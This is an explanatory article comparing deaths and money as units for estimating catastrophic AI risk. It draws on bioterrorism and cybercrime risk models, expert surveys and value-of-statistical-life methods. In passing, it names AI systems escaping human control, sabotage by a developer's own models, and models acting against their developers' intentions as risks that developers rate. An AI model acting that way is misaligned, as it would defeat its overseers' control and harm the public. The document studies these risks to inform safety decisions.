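# Expected Deaths or Money as the Main Unit for AI Catastrophe Estimates

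## Catastrophe estimates and the units they are stated in

An estimate of catastrophic risk from an AI system gives the chance that the system will contribute to very large-scale harm, and the size of that harm. These estimates concern frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The harms are typically biological or chemical attacks that someone prepared with a model's help, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and AI systems escaping human control. Companies and regulators want such estimates because they have to decide how much risk is too much.

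The two main units for the size of a harm are deaths and money. An estimate's headline unit is the one used for its main figure. The choice hardly matters for a single kind of harm, but it matters when comparing the harm from a pathogen with the harm from a bank theft, or one developer with another.

### Risk and expected harm

Safety engineers describe a risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards. They prefer it to the one in ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, which defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and so includes beneficial effects. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also use probability and severity. They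 note that severity can be expressed as an exact number, a range (e.g. 10,000 to 100,000 deaths) or a word such as "severe".

With a number for each quantity, one can multiply. Expected harm is the probability of each outcome times its harm, summed over all the outcomes, usually for one year:

$$\text{expected harm} = p_1 h_1 + p_2 h_2 + \dots + p_n h_n$$

If a system creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and no other danger, its expected harm is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year. Expected harm measured in deaths is called expected fatalities. The figure of 10 is an average over far more years than anyone will observe the system. On average, 999 years out of 1,000 would have no deaths, and one would have 10,000.

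Very different dangers share that average:

| Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least one such event in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 10 | 0.003% |
| about 1 in 800 million | 8 billion | 10 | 0.000004% |

Over thirty years, the first system would almost certainly kill people, around 300 on average, while the second would most likely kill no one, and an observer might conclude that it posed no danger. The last row represents the deaths of roughly everyone alive, but multiplying deaths by probability gives it about the same expected deaths as a hundred deaths every ten years.

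Koessler and colleagues find that regulators of older dangerous industries set fatality limits as several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than as one expected value. These limits are usually shown on an F/N diagram, which has a number of deaths N on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency F of events at least that deadly on the vertical axis. Adding up the heights of the curve at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives expected deaths per year. In the worked example, the curve is flat at 0.001 up to N = 10,000 and then drops to zero, so the total is 10. The curve can't be recovered from the total, because many curves have the same total. Regulators also disagree about where the curve should lie. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly likelihood ranges from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

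### Per year, per incident, or ever

An expected value is meaningless without a time period. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor explains that assessors fix an interval, typically one year, to keep their likelihoods bounded and consistent. Aviation instead uses flight-hours, and the nuclear industry uses reactor-years. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think twelve months may fit the business cycle well, with the drawback that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside the window.

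A yearly total adds up the harm from every incident in the year, whereas a single-incident figure covers one event. Suppose criminals use a model to commit 2,000 thefts a year of $1 million each. The yearly total is $2 billion, and the largest incident is $1 million. A rule with a threshold of $1 billion per incident would never apply, while one with a threshold of $1 billion per year would apply by July. In an engineered pandemic, by contrast, one event would cause nearly all of the year's harm, so the two figures would be almost the same. A per-incident rule is therefore consistently more lenient toward harm spread across many small incidents.

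A one-off probability is the chance that something happens at all, or within some number of years. The MIRI essay uses one for human extinction from AI, taken from a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median answer was 5–10%, depending on how the question was worded. The essay warns that this is the total risk from an entire field, and not necessarily the annual risk of a particular project. Converting it to a yearly figure requires choosing a time horizon. A 5% chance spread evenly over 25 years is about 0.2% a year, and over a century about 0.05%.

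Dividing the result among developers is even harder. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase, in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. They leave open which baseline to measure the increase from, which could be a world without current AI systems or one where competitors' systems are already out.

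Expert surveys also report multi-year probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. At a constant rate, 10% over five years is about 2.1% a year. The study's examples of a catastrophe are more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Some of the catastrophes included in that probability may therefore be financial losses in which no one dies, so it can't be converted into a number of deaths. According to MIT FutureTech, which hosts the results, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so the study kept some information about the range of outcomes that a single figure would leave out.

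### Two meanings of "dollars"

An estimate in dollars is ambiguous in a way that an estimate in deaths is not, because it can refer to either economic damage or monetized harm. Economic damage is loss that is financial to begin with, such as stolen funds, repair bills and the lost output of an idle factory. Monetized harm also includes deaths and injuries that somebody has converted into money, commonly using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death divided by the size of that cut.

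Two measures in dollars can rank the same events in opposite orders. Suppose an attack on a power grid costs $2 billion in repairs and lost output and kills 300 people. Its economic damage is $2 billion, and its monetized harm, at an illustrative $10 million per death, is $5 billion. Now suppose the earlier attack with 10,000 deaths does only $1 billion of economic damage. Its economic damage is half that of the grid attack, but its monetized harm is $101 billion, about twenty times larger.

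Heavy industry tends to measure injuries and deaths separately from financial losses. The former ExxonMobil assessor describes a practice of estimating the expected loss from shutdowns and repairs in money, but sorting injuries into categories (first aid, hospitalization, long-term disability, fatality) that have no price. A company might still have a maximum it will spend to deal with a given category, which is a price of a sort. MIRI's essayist adds that one can in theory measure any consequence in money if one is willing to put a price on it. Many industries choose not to, or do so indirectly.

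### The case for a common unit

Koessler and colleagues give the main argument against leaving each danger in its natural unit, such as deaths for pathogens and dollars for hacking. They discuss risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which are limits on what a model can do before extra safeguards become necessary. A risk threshold can use the same unit for different risks, such as the expected number of fatalities or the amount of economic damage in US dollars. A company or regulator can then set the same threshold for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and allocate safety resources between them consistently. If a company sets capability thresholds one at a time, for example for autonomy and then for persuasion, it may unintentionally accept much more risk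 in one domain than in the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that thresholds are not strictly necessary for this consistency, because a company could also estimate risks in a common unit and budget according to those estimates.

A company can afford only one of two safeguards. One would prevent 8 expected deaths a year from biological misuse, and the other would prevent $30 million a year in expected theft. Comparing them requires a common unit, and the result depends on the exchange rate between deaths and money. The biological safeguard is worth more if preventing a death is valued above $3.75 million, and the theft safeguard is worth more if it is valued below that. If the company picks one without stating a rate, its choice still implies a rate on one side of that figure.

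The dollar example needs some care. Economic damage excludes deaths, so it cannot by itself put hacking and pathogens on one scale. Expected fatalities have the same problem because they exclude theft. Covering both means converting one kind of harm into the other, which requires putting a price on a life.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of AI risk rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement, because past incidents supply little data. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that must stay below a risk threshold has a motive to produce a low estimate, and the process leaves it plenty of room to do so. They also describe how much to value a human life, or future generations, as a "thorny" normative judgement, and they expect it to be harder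 for a whole society to agree on than for one person to decide. But they point out that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they develop or deploy a model. They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them for as long as the estimates stay unreliable.

Reliability remains a concern in later work. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements, and the participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking. *Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the impossibility of listing every relevant event, since many potential harms from frontier AI have neither occurred nor been seriously imagined. Expected harm is a sum over such a list, so a scenario nobody thought of counts as zero. This error affects totals in both deaths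 and dollars, so it is more a reason to distrust the figure than to prefer either unit.

Deaths have a slight advantage as a unit because they are easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators and companies may want to start with harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as fatalities, provided they do not then neglect the rest. Many other harms are harder to estimate. The April 2026 version of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives discrimination and human-rights harms as examples, and notes that there is no relevant historical data for loss of control.

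### What developers publish

Developers generally do not publish numeric estimates of the risk that remains after their safeguards. In December 2025, the MIRI essayist knew of no major AI lab that had released anything like one. The same month, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One of their many criteria was whether a policy defined a maximum risk, expressed as probability and severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this criterion, often because their thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

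Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published more than most developers, but it states its risk ratings in words. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines expected damages in a footnote as above: probability times size, summed over all potential harms. The company says it sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally. The ratings it published include "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by its own models and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research. Because that rating has no figure behind it, readers cannot tell how large the shortfall is.

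In April Anthropic used the rating "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings (models acting against their developers' intentions where the damage could be great) from "very low" to "low". Ratings like these rank risks but have no unit, so nobody can add them or calculate how many times greater a "low" risk is than a "very low" one.

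The August report outlined a calculation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic split each part of the misalignment risk it covered into three factors: the probability that the problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. With invented numbers, 1% × 10,000 deaths × 10% again gives ten expected deaths. Mowshowitz accepts the split as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. Anthropic argued for its conclusion in words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

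The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its July *AI Safety Index* (2026). It urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. Until the companies do this, anyone comparing two developers by expected harm has to use estimates from outside the companies or invent figures for illustration.

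## Deaths in bioweapon models and dollars in cyberattack models

Two research non-profits, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), have published detailed estimates of how much harm AI could add to cyberattacks and biological attacks. The estimates don't rate particular developers. The researchers take a type of attack, estimate its yearly harm without AI, and then estimate it again assuming attackers have an AI model of a given ability. Their cyber risk models measure harm in dollars and their biological risk model measures it in deaths, although the risk models have almost the same structure.

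### From a capability score to a yearly figure

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, say that a risk model needs a scenario that traces the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and an estimate of that scenario's likelihood and severity. An AI model's score on a hacking or biology test is only an input to a risk model. The score is not in units of harm, so a developer that publishes only the score has not yet estimated a risk.

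Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, get from the score to the risk in six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the danger reasonably well, with different attackers, targets and types of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success.
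3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. This is the baseline.
4. Pick indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on benchmarks (standardised tests).
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given score. The change is called uplift.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range of yearly harm.

The calculation at the centre is a product:

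$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{harm per success}$$

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. That makes 10 successes and $50 million in losses a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, annual losses would rise about fivefold (1.5 to the fourth power), to roughly $250 million, though no single increase would look dramatic.

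The first three factors give only the number of successful attacks per year. The fourth introduces the unit of harm, and one could also multiply the 10 successes by deaths or days of lost hospital care per attack. Murray and colleagues say that the risk domain can guide the choice of harm and unit, and for cyberattacks they chose economic damage in US dollars. They intend to use the same method for biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but have tested it mostly on cyber risk.

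Nobody knows any of the four factors exactly, so the experts give a best guess with a range for each. A computer then draws values from those ranges many thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The result is a distribution, which supports claims such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage this year".

### Cyberattacks in dollars

In a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the same group (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used the method to build nine models of different kinds of attack, expressing the risk of each as expected economic damage per year. In seven of the nine, the best AI systems of the time raised expected damage above the baseline. The estimates rose significantly again for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks the report used. AI mostly increased the number of attempted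 attacks in some scenarios, while in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

These estimates rest on thin evidence. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift for one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates in large numbers. The simulated experts gave lower estimates of total risk than the human ones. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, so damage per attack, the factor measured in dollars, is among the least settled. The report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

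Its comparisons are more reliable and depend less on the dollar. If AI doubles the number of successful attacks in one scenario without changing the kind of attack, it doubles the expected harm in any unit. The unit matters only when someone compares different scenarios or adds them up.

One can also skip the individual scenarios, take the total damage from cybercrime today and ask by what percentage AI would raise it. That requires a decent figure for the total, and published estimates run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a GovAI report, reviewed 27 estimates and then made their own. They arrived at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The parts are:

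- about $200 billion that individuals lose directly, mostly money that criminals steal or trick them out of, scaled up from a US survey
- about $200 billion in direct losses and response costs for businesses (ransoms, investigators, replacement equipment, legal fees), scaled up from a UK government survey
- about $100 billion in additional spending on defence

The third item is a slightly odd kind of damage, because it would go up if companies reacted to AI by buying better security, even if fewer attacks succeeded.

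One of the methods they reviewed shows why the interval is so wide. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. If victims report only a tenth of their losses, and losses elsewhere scale with GDP (a factor of 3.8), the world total is 16.6 × 10 × 3.8, or about $630 billion. If they report 90%, the total is about $70 billion, a ninth as much.

With a baseline of $500 billion, a 20% increase would add $100 billion a year, and a 2% increase would add $10 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues doubt that anyone could detect such increments directly in the data. The $500 billion estimate has nonetheless become a reference point. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, fits its figures for ten kinds of cybercrime so that they add up to that total.

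GovAI's other cyber estimate, Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), covers one rare type of event, an attack by malware that spreads by itself and destroys or locks data. They assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers do the hardest part of the work, and that developers released the models openly without safeguards. Under their risk model, expected damage from the first major worm of the year rises by roughly $1–10 billion. They also asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate total damage from such worms, and the median estimates rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per round and predates Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability was a large step up. Halstead and Righetti now think the respondents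 were too conservative in forecasting when AI would reach this ability.

They could use real cases to estimate the harm per attack. They put the damage from WannaCry, a worm of May 2017, at about $1 billion, and from NotPetya, a month later, at about $10 billion. Worst-case versions of the two might have cost around $100 billion. Even this evidence is uncertain, since the cybercrime report, which they wrote with a third author, mentions a high-end figure of $10 billion for WannaCry alone. But estimates of a real event that differ tenfold are still a better starting point than bioweapon models have.

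### Epidemics in deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks what a biology evaluation result would mean for the number of deaths. The report covers only individuals or very small groups who deliberately start an epidemic. It leaves out states, larger organisations and weapons that do not spread from person to person.

Righetti's model has six parameters, which correspond closely to the four factors above. The first four give the number of serious attempts per year: how many people have a given level of training, what share could do the technical work, what share would get past the authorities, and what share would try. The fifth is the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic, meaning at least 10,000 deaths, and the sixth is the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

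The main AI scenario assumes a system that substantially raises the technical success rate of science graduates in a controlled trial and also helps with planning, with no safeguards in place. Righetti's estimates, with 90% ranges, are:

| | Without further AI progress | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

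The difference is 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti converts this to about $100 billion a year, using a value of a statistical life of $8.75 million. In a second scenario, where AI also helps discover new viruses, the expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 2,000 deaths a year without the AI system and 8,000 with it, which is the same baseline as the model's but a smaller increase. They had read Righetti's draft first, which may have biased their answers toward its estimates.

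A 0.15% chance of an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths, Righetti's central figure for its size, gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti's figure is 2,000. The 2,000 seems to be the median of the simulations, which is what Righetti calls it in one of the charts. Expected harm in the strict sense is the mean, which can be much higher than the median in a distribution with a long upper tail. A lognormal distribution (a standard choice for quantities with such a tail, and the one Righetti uses for most inputs) with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000 has a mean of about 9,000. The choice between median and mean can therefore change the figure more than fourfold.

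### Why the harm term is a judgement

No one has ever deliberately started an epidemic of this kind, so there are no death counts to use. Righetti uses natural epidemics as a stand-in and compares three studies of them. One implies around 20 million deaths per event. The other two and a survey of forecasters give averages of roughly 1 to 4.5 million, which come mostly from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without those extreme cases, the averages fall to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

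Expected deaths are proportional to the average death toll per epidemic. Raising that average from 0.4 million to 4.5 million, with the same chance of an attack, increases the result elevenfold. The historical record isn't enough to choose between these averages, because an attacker would not pick a virus at random from those found in nature. An attacker might choose a virus that is easy to produce, which would probably be milder, but is also trying to do harm, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely. The forecasters, especially the subject-matter experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the natural record implies. Righetti chose a range from 100,000 deaths, about the size of an Ebola outbreak in the model, to 10 million, somewhat below the toll of COVID-19.

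The reviewers' answers reflect the same difficulty, varying more with each step toward real-world harm. Their estimates spanned about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths.

Deaths are not an inherently vaguer unit than dollars. If the model had used economic damage, Righetti would have needed the cost of a deliberate epidemic, and there is no record of that either. Bioweapon models use deaths and cyberattack models use dollars mainly because those are the harms people have recorded for similar events. Historians and epidemiologists count the dead in epidemics, while police forces, insurers and business surveys record what cybercrime costs. Choosing the unit that has data is sensible for a single model, but it means that nobody chose the units so that the models could be compared.

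### Deaths missing from cyber estimates

Lukosiute and colleagues list death and lost quality of life among the "indirect" costs of cybercrime, along with interrupted business, damaged reputations and stolen intellectual property. They leave out all indirect costs because these are too hard to estimate. The $500 billion figure therefore excludes deaths and is not evidence that cybercrime kills nobody.

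WannaCry, for example, disrupted hospitals in the UK's National Health Service and led to 19,000 cancelled appointments. To price a serious bug in safety-critical software, *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses the UK health department's estimate that WannaCry cost £92 million, or about $120 million. Neither the number of cancellations nor the cost estimate shows how many patients got worse or died because their treatment came late. If, purely for illustration, one cancellation in 1,000 led to a death, the 19 deaths would be valued at $166 million at Righetti's rate, which is more than the estimated cost of the whole attack.

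Power cuts raise the same problem on a larger scale. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe starts from a damage figure, $100 billion, and works out how large an attack would have to be to reach it. The answer is a blackout for around 100 million people that lasts roughly a week. The share of them who would die hardly matters for whether the attack reaches $100 billion of economic damage, but it matters a great deal for how bad the attack is:

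| Deaths among 100 million people (invented rates) | Deaths | Value at $8.75 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | $0.9 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | $8.8 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | $87.5 billion |

The dollar figure for economic damage is close to the whole harm in the first row and about half of it in the last. Past attacks don't help in choosing between the rows, because van der Merwe's blackout is four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. For the most severe cyberattacks, the modeller therefore has much the same problem as Righetti, because nobody has observed the harm term, and the good loss data from ordinary cybercrime give dollars little advantage.

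### Economic damage missing from epidemic estimates

Righetti's headline figure, by contrast, counts only deaths and leaves out illness, lost schooling and economic damage. An appendix uses studies of past pandemics to estimate the economic damage at about $0.57 million of lost output per death. At that rate, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost the world economy about $1.4 trillion, or 1.3% of a year's output.

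Omitting lost output makes little difference to the total monetized harm. Each death adds $8.75 million plus $0.57 million in lost output, so lost output is only about 6% of the sum (more if one uses a lower value per death). But the omission is serious when comparing bioweapons with cyberattacks on economic damage alone. The 12,000 additional deaths a year imply about $6.8 billion of lost output a year (12,000 × $0.57 million), which falls within the $1–10 billion that Halstead and Righetti attribute to AI-enabled worms.

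The dollar value of lost output is an imperfect measure of harm, because losing a dollar hurts a poor household more than a rich one, and poorer countries tend to lose more relative to their income in pandemics. Righetti tries a rough correction factor of 1.25 but excludes it from the results.

A reader who wants to compare the two dangers can work out the economic damage missing from the biological estimate with a multiplication, because Righetti gives a number for it. The $500 billion figure for cybercrime comes with no comparable figure for deaths, so filling that gap would take new research.

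### Forecasts in deaths, in dollars, and in either

Expert surveys also need units, because forecasters need to know what counts as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used three different choices of unit.

One survey question defined catastrophe by deaths alone. It asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the probability by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 5% chance means at least 40 million expected deaths, or about 1.6 million a year until 2050. This is over a hundred times Righetti's 12,000, partly because Righetti models one kind of attack with AI of a specified ability, while the survey covers every way AI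 could cause mass death.

Another question measured harm only in money, using the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The $24 billion difference covers only reported losses, mostly American ones. Scaling it to the world as Lukosiute and colleagues scaled the FBI's figures gives somewhere between $100 billion and $900 billion a year, depending on how much goes unreported.

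The third question was whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%.

The question's two thresholds differ greatly in monetary value. At $8.75 million per death, 50 deaths come to about $440 million, less than half a percent of the $100 billion damage threshold. A train crash that killed 60 people would count if AI caused it, but a cyberattack that killed 40 and did $90 billion of damage would not, even though its total harm in dollars would be well over a hundred times greater. The death threshold is also much easier to meet. Accidents that kill more than 50 people are familiar in transport and industry, whereas Halstead and Righetti's figure for NotPetya, plausibly the most damaging cyberattack so far, is only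 a tenth of $100 billion.

The mixed question is practical because it covers both a deadly accident and a ruinous theft without requiring anyone to agree on a price for a life. But the 62% can't be converted into expected harm, and neither can the probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where a catastrophe could also be either deaths or financial loss. To get even a minimum for expected deaths or dollar losses, the Forecasting Research Institute would have to ask about each separately.

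## How lives are converted into money and life-years

The $8.75 million that Righetti put on each death is a value of a statistical life (VSL). Regulators use such values in cost-benefit analysis, where they compare a measure's costs and benefits, normally in money. Economists estimate them from what people pay for a small cut in their own risk of death, rather than by asking what a life is worth.

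### From a small risk to the value of a statistical life

Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The VSL for this group is therefore $10 million. The example is from EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of questions and answers by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Dividing one person's payment by the cut in risk gives the same figure:

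$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\$100}{1/100{,}000} = \$10 \text{ million}$$

Nobody in the group pays $10 million or learns whose death the money prevented. The EPA once proposed quoting the value per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million equals $10 per micro-risk, which is harder to mistake for the price of a person.

Much of the evidence for the $100 comes from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe jobs that are otherwise similar, and economists estimate the difference with a regression, a statistical method that separates the effect of risk on pay from other effects:

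$$\text{yearly wage} = a + b \times \text{risk of death} + c \times \text{education} + d \times \text{experience} + \dots$$

If risk is measured in deaths per 10,000 workers a year, b is the extra pay for one more death per 10,000. A b of $1,400 would mean a VSL of $1,400 × 10,000 = $14 million. Spending on products such as smoke detectors, bike helmets and safer cars can provide similar evidence.

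The wage method assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are, which they may not. Dangerous jobs are also often dirty or exhausting, and if the regression doesn't control for this, it counts extra pay for those conditions as pay for danger, which makes the estimate too high. The people who take such jobs may also mind risk less than others do, which would make the estimate too low for the general population.

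Surveys avoid these problems by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death. But the money is hypothetical, and people are bad at telling tiny risks apart. If respondents offer $100 for a cut of 1 in 100,000 and the same for a cut of 2 in 100,000, the VSL is $10 million or $5 million, depending on which question the researcher asked.

The evidence behind official figures can be old. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2024), in *Revisiting EPA's Value per Statistical Life*, trace the EPA's figure to 17 wage studies and five surveys from 1974 to 1991. EPA (2024) concedes in its guidelines for economic analysis that the data may reflect outdated preferences. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, point to newer evidence in a 2025 review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which covered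 277 studies from 49 countries.

### Current official values

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025. This figure took effect on March 20, 2026, and appears in DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates as prices and incomes change. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million for risks in 2026, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, March 2026). The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the analysis.

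An agency multiplies the VSL by the number of deaths it expects a rule to prevent. If a road safety rule would prevent 20 deaths a year, its benefit at DOT's rate is $284 million a year, and the rule passes if it costs less than that.

DOT's value of a statistical life (VSL) was $9.1 million for 2012, and it has risen since then only because of inflation and growth in real incomes. Ten expected deaths a year were worth $91 million at the 2012 rate and are worth $142 million now, although the danger is the same. Anyone comparing two monetized estimates therefore needs to know which year's VSL each one used.

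At DOT's rate, Righetti's 12,000 additional deaths a year from bioterrorism come to about $170 billion instead of $100 billion. The HHS range gives $79 billion to $258 billion, a factor of a little over three. The number of deaths is much more uncertain, since Righetti's 90% range for the scenario with AI spans a factor of about 250. The choice between a biological safeguard and a theft safeguard in the first section is the same at any value in the HHS range, because even the lowest is above the break-even value of $3.75 million per death.

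### Small risks and known victims

The VSL applies to small changes in risk. The EPA says that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, and that its rules typically cut people's yearly risk by at most 1 in 1,000. If payment in the worked case rose in proportion to risk, someone who would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have to pay $10,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 1,000, which many households would struggle to find, and $1 million to remove a risk of 1 in 10, which very few could. To avoid certain death, the most a person could pay is everything they own, and most people would not accept certain death for any amount of money.

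The value of a statistical life (VSL) works for many estimates of AI risk. Righetti's 12,000 expected deaths a year, spread over 8 billion people, add 1.5 in a million to each person's yearly risk. At a VSL of $8.75 million, avoiding that risk is worth about $13 a year to each person. Both the risk and the payment are of ordinary size. But multiplying expected deaths by the VSL does not work for human extinction.

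The value people place on avoiding a death may also depend on its cause. The EPA's economists concluded in 2010 that people probably pay more to avoid a fatal cancer than a fatal accident, partly because of the long illness and partly out of dread. They proposed a "cancer differential", but the EPA still uses one value for all causes of death by default. An engineered plague seems at least as dreadful as cancer, so the standard VSL may understate what people would pay to avoid one. Wages in dangerous jobs are also weak evidence of what people would pay to prevent a million deaths at once, because workers in those jobs mostly die one at a time.

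### When the victims are poor

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so the VSL rises with income. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage change in VSL for a 1% change in income. HHS assumes an elasticity of 1.0, so its VSL grows in proportion to real earnings, by about 1.1% a year.

An analyst can use the same assumption to move a VSL from country A to country B:

$$\text{VSL}_B = \text{VSL}_A \times \left(\frac{\text{income}_B}{\text{income}_A}\right)^{\text{elasticity}}$$

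If an attack kills 10,000 Americans, the deaths cost $142 billion at DOT's rate. If it kills 10,000 people in a country with a tenth of the income, they cost $14.2 billion with an income elasticity of 1, and about $4.5 billion with an elasticity of 1.5. Both attacks would count equally in an estimate of expected deaths.

The best-known dispute over this came in 1995, with the second assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. A chapter on the social costs of climate change drew on studies that valued a death in a rich country at ten or more times a death in a poor one. Campaigners and developing countries protested. Rich countries had emitted most of the greenhouse gases, and many of the deaths would occur elsewhere. The economists replied that they were estimating what people with a given income would give up for safety,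 not measuring human worth. Governments recorded in the summary they approved that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

The economists' reply works well when the people who pay for a safety measure also benefit from it. If a poor country's government valued road safety at $14.2 million per death, it would spend money on crash barriers that its citizens would rather spend on food or clinics. The reply is much weaker when someone else creates the risk, because the value should then reflect what the victims would demand before accepting the danger, not what they could afford to pay for protection. Most harms from frontier AI are of this kind. A few companies in rich or fairly rich countries build the systems, and an epidemic would spread beyond those countries.

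One remedy is to use a single VSL for everyone, as Righetti did. Purely fatal harms then rank exactly as they do in deaths, because the analyst multiplies every death by the same constant. The constant affects only comparisons with theft and other economic damage.

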